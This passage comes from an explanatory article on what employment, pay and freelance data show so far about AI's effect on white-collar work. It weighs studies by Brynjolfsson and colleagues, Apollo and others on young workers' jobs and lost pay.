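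So AI could be doing a fifth of white-collar work by 2030 if it becomes much cheaper per task and adoption speeds up considerably. That is more than in Anthropic's substantial scenario, where AI automates tasks worth 14 percent of cognitive pay, and hours of AI use are so far growing at a rate closer to the modest scenario. Mayfield's forecast is even harder to meet because it counts whole roles, and AI companies can earn $600 billion from doing parts of jobs while employers keep nearly everyone who holds them.

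## What employment and pay data show so far

Researchers look for lost pay in employment and pay records because AI companies' revenue doesn't show how much workers have lost. US records show no large fall in white-collar employment since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but they do show that employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI. Researchers disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused and whether AI has lowered anyone's pay.

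### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses an ADP sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by the 2023 exposure labels, divides them into five groups and compares workers of different ages.

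Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent, and employment in the group of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by 10 percent in the other three. This left young workers' employment in the two exposed groups 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three. Older workers had no comparable gap.

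The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025, so it is still growing, though no faster than before. It comes from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Young people already in those jobs have not become more likely to leave or lose them.

The decline in young workers' employment is also greatest in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that a rise of one standard deviation in automated use was associated with a fall of about 10 percent in young workers' employment. There was no such decline in occupations where people mostly work together with Claude, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster there.

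By a rough estimate, the shortfall is worth about 0.5 percent of total US pay, or $65 billion a year. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in a similar ADP sample, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). The missing jobs are therefore about 0.8 percent of current employment, and the pay estimate assumes they would have paid 60 percent of the average. The estimate is probably too high even if AI caused the whole gap, because ADP's sample has a larger share of exposed jobs than the economy as a whole and some of the people who missed out found other work.

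### Whether AI caused the gap

ChatGPT appeared while the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates, which hurt technology firms and other employers that had relied on low rates to expand. Many had also overhired during the pandemic. To test such explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations that differed in AI exposure but were otherwise similar. The table shows by how many percentage points young workers' employment growth in the most exposed group trailed growth in the least exposed group, with 95 percent margins of error.

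| What the comparison adjusts for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 ± 7 | 19.3 ± 6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 ± 8 | 17.4 ± 7 |
| Working from home | 15.2 ± 9 | 18.5 ± 9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 ± 10 | 5.9 ± 15 |
| All three | 8.0 ± 11 | 5.1 ± 15 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, which kept widening long after rates peaked. But adjusting for education cuts the gap by half or more, and what remains could be due to chance.

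One possible explanation is that the job market for young graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Another is that AI is best at the kind of work graduates do, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree, which favours the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

Exposed occupations held up better than others during the pandemic, which also complicates the comparison. By November 2022 they had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other jobs, and they have fallen further since, so the later decline seems to be more than a return to normal. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

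The Stanford lab summarises conflicting results from other researchers. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring in exposed jobs. But their measure of remote work makes little difference in the ADP data. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that US firms that adopted AI cut junior employment sharply compared with firms that didn't, while senior employment hardly changed.

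Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but the changes at each firm were unrelated to whether it encouraged staff to use AI. If AI had directly replaced young Danes, one would expect larger declines at the firms that encouraged its use. AI could still have contributed, since staff can use chatbots without encouragement and a firm might delay hiring because it expects AI to improve.

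AI probably explains some of the US decline, because general causes such as interest rates don't explain why the decline is concentrated where people use AI to automate. The education result makes it hard to attribute the full 19 percent to AI.

### Employment as a whole

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Lichtenberg reports that US unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, with about as many job openings as unemployed people. McCrory also found that unemployment had not worsened among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates, relative to everyone else.

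*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, March 2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI, but some signs of slower hiring at ages 22 to 25, according to Digital Watch's *AI exposure highlights jobs most at risk*. The paper has since been updated.

McCrory's finding is compatible with the ADP data. US statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job doesn't raise any occupation's unemployment rate. Other graduates take work in less exposed occupations and don't count as unemployed.

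Dario Amodei's May 2025 forecast, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, is much further from the data. If young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI kept falling at its average pace since November 2022, it would be about 22 percent below its 2022 level by May 2030. Unemployment would also have to more than double to reach the low end of the 10 to 20 percent he said was possible. His deadline is over three years away, so the forecast could come true, but only if AI's effects grew much faster than they have so far.

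Changes in employment and pay vary widely among office occupations. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, lists these changes between 2022 and 2024, with pay adjusted for inflation. The table shows some of the larger occupations and two with steep declines.

| Occupation | Change in employment | Change in real pay |
|---|---|---|
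| Financial and investment analysts | +16.9% | −0.2% |
| Software developers | +7.8% | +1.3% |
| Lawyers | +5.7% | +4.0% |
| Accountants and auditors | +3.3% | +0.4% |
| Customer service representatives | −5.3% | +2.6% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | −6.1% | +2.2% |
| Writers and authors | −11.5% | −12.7% |
| Computer programmers | −17.2% | −6.1% |

Employers added professionals and cut clerks, much as they did before generative AI. The fall in programmer jobs may partly reflect a change in job titles, because many people who write code are now called software developers. It is more plausible that AI has reduced both jobs and pay for writers.

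Layoffs remain rare. Economist Guy Berger's *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (2026) reports that new weekly claims for unemployment benefits stayed below 200,000 for two consecutive weeks in September, lower than in the first half of the year. Job advertisements on Indeed were also slightly above their level a year earlier, after almost four years of declines. Low layoffs don't rule out an effect on young workers, since employers can shrink a team by not replacing people who leave.

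### Apollo's estimate of lost pay

Edlich and Slok's main result is that AI has reduced pay without reducing employment. They estimate that 5.8 million Americans in highly exposed jobs lose a combined $28 billion a year in pay.

They used US Bureau of Labor Statistics data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, and classed an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on Massenkoff and McCrory's measure of Claude use. They then compared how pay in the exposed occupations and the others changed after ChatGPT:

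log(real pay) = occupation's usual level + general change in that year + β × (exposed, 2023 or later)

The last term is β for exposed occupations from 2023 onwards and zero otherwise. The estimate of β for pay is −0.067, which means that pay in exposed occupations was about 6.5 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept up with pay in other occupations. Edlich and Slok describe this as 6.7 percent slower wage growth, but the formula measures the level of pay.

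Only 11 of the 321 occupations count as exposed, and customer service representatives make up nearly half of their 5.8 million workers. Representatives' real pay rose by 2.6 percent between 2022 and 2024, compared with 0.4 percent for the average occupation. Weighted by number of workers, real pay across the 11 occupations rose by about 0.8 percent. Some of the 6.7 percent may therefore have arisen during the pandemic, because the study compares pay since 2023 with the average for 2015 to 2022.

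The result also depends heavily on the cut-off of 0.5:

| Minimum score to count as exposed | Estimated effect on pay |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.9% |
| 0.5 | −6.7% |
| 0.6 | −1.7%, could be chance |

Edlich and Slok call the finding robust because all three estimates are negative. But most of the effect disappears when the cut-off is raised to 0.6, which removes just four occupations with about a ninth of the affected workers. For those four to make that much difference, their pay would have to be roughly 15 percent behind, but their real pay fell by between 0.2 and 5.4 percent from 2022 to 2024.

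The study's largest effect, a 24.3 percent loss for service workers, is even less reliable. Medical transcriptionists appear to be the only service occupation among the 11, and they make up 0.03 percent of the workforce.

The Bureau advises against using its pay estimates to track changes over time. It combines three years of surveys to produce each year's estimates, so the 2023 figures still include answers from before ChatGPT's release.

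The $28 billion is the 6.7 percent multiplied by the number of workers and their average pay, which must be about $72,000. It equals 0.2 percent of all US wages and salaries, or 0.3 percent of white-collar wages and salaries. If pay in the same jobs were only 1.9 percent lower, the loss would be about $8 billion. Edlich and Slok call $28 billion a conservative lower bound because AI use may be wider than Claude's records show. But the estimate changes with the cut-off, so the true loss could easily be smaller.

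Other economists were also unconvinced. According to ifeng's summary of a CNBC report, Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute considered the sample too small. He added that firms that save money on software may spend it on other staff, whose higher pay would make exposed workers look worse off by comparison. Daron Acemoglu saw no convincing evidence yet that AI had affected the wages of any industry or group, though he thought it was affecting entry-level jobs.

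Two other studies conflict with Apollo's result. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers were adjusting the number of young workers, not their base pay. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings in highly exposed occupations rose after ChatGPT appeared.

Hiring fewer juniors can raise average pay without anyone getting a raise. Suppose an occupation has 80 senior workers earning $100,000 each and 20 juniors earning $50,000 each, for an average of $90,000. If the number of juniors falls to 16, the average rises to about $91,700. This effect could explain some of the rise in earnings that Chen and colleagues found. It would also hide part of any real pay cut, so the lack of a loss in other studies isn't enough reason to dismiss Apollo's finding.

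### Freelance contracts

Freelance work should respond to AI sooner than employment does, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting projects. Freelance work also includes people outside rich countries, for whom payroll evidence is scarce. Freelancers in India, for example, compete with Americans for the same contracts.

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand fell by about 7 percent in the categories most exposed to language models. Education, work history and client ratings also became weaker predictors of whom clients would hire, while hourly rate became a stronger one. Clients who can improve a draft with AI may see less reason to pay for an expert.

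Small, simple freelance projects have declined most. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) cites figures from the data company Vollna showing that postings fell in 11 of Upwork's 12 main categories in 2025, including by 32 percent in writing and 20 percent in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell 29.3 percent, compared with 19.1 percent for all projects. Upwork told investors that AI was reducing contracts worth $500 or less.

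These figures count projects, not pay, and larger projects can make up for lost small ones. The number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative work nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, while revenue per contract fell 13 percent. Together, these changes imply that revenue from such work rose about 65 percent.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a report produced with Upwork in November 2026, also finds that demand is shifting towards larger projects that involve AI. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the details. Compared with other projects in the same field and month, fixed-price AI-related projects had 52 percent higher budgets. Hourly ones involved 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days, but offered hourly rates only 1.5 percent higher. The comparison doesn't show that AI caused these differences,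 since clients may mention AI more often in ambitious projects.

Upwork is a useful early indicator but a very small part of the wage bill. Clients spent $914 million through it in the third quarter of 2026 (Upwork, 2026). At that rate, a year's spending equals about 0.012 percent of $30 trillion. Employers also have more reasons to keep a permanent employee than clients have to rehire a freelancer.

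### The record-low labour share

Workers at US businesses outside farming received 52.8 percent of what those businesses produced in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports that profit margins reached a record at the same time. One would expect workers' share to fall if AI were replacing paid work, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario.

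The timing of the decline doesn't fit AI very well. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind it to a decade of older automation, cost-cutting and investment, mostly before the AI boom. In its tracker of AI-driven change, the Stanford lab counts the rising share of income going to capital as strong evidence of a transformation, but describes it as continuing a long-running trend. The lab also finds no break in productivity growth.

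AI's measured effects are also too small to explain much of the decline in labour's share. US GDP is about $31 trillion, so Apollo's $28 billion would lower the share by less than 0.1 percentage points. Even if AI were responsible for all $65 billion of young workers' missing pay, and no other workers earned it instead, the share would fall by about 0.2 points.

Real wages fell by 0.4 percent in the year to June 2026, and some reports have linked the fall to AI. The figure comes from the Employment Cost Index, which largely removes the drop in average pay that can occur when hiring shifts from technology and professional services to restaurants and health care. Inflation is a more likely cause of the fall. Daco points to higher oil prices, and wage growth has also slowed to roughly its pre-pandemic pace after employers competed hard for staff in 2021 and 2022.

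### How large an effect could go unnoticed

A study may find no significant effect because none exists or because its data are too noisy to show one. As a rule of thumb, an effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error for a study to detect it four times out of five. The table applies this rule to the ADP and Apollo results.

| Comparison | Smallest effect the study would usually detect |
|---|---|
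| ADP, employment at ages 22–25, no adjustments | 10 percentage points |
| ADP, employment at ages 22–25, all adjustments | 16 percentage points |
| ADP, employment at ages 35–40, no adjustments | 9 percentage points |
| Apollo, employment | 22 percent |
| Apollo, pay | 5 percent |

Apollo's finding of no effect on employment is very weak because its 95 percent range runs from a 21 percent fall to an 11 percent rise. The ADP data rule out a large loss of jobs among experienced workers, but a loss of a few percent could easily go undetected.

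Comparisons between occupations can also miss losses shared by all of them. If AI held back all office salaries by 2 percent, a study comparing programmers with accountants would find no effect. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* warns that exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides AI, such as how much they depend on immigrant workers, and that lasting effects would probably take years to appear in the data.

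National unemployment figures would show mass displacement but not small job losses. If AI had displaced 1 percent of US white-collar workers and half of them had found other work, unemployment would be about 0.3 percentage points higher, a change that could easily have other causes. One percent of the global white-collar wage bill is $300 billion a year, twice the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest AI developers. Workers could therefore already have lost more to AI than these companies take in, without a clear sign in the unemployment figures.

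Apollo's figures end in 2025 and ADP's in June 2026, so neither covers the second half of 2026, when the best Remote Labor Index scores rose sharply. If employers respond to that improvement, the effect will appear in payrolls in 2027 at the earliest.
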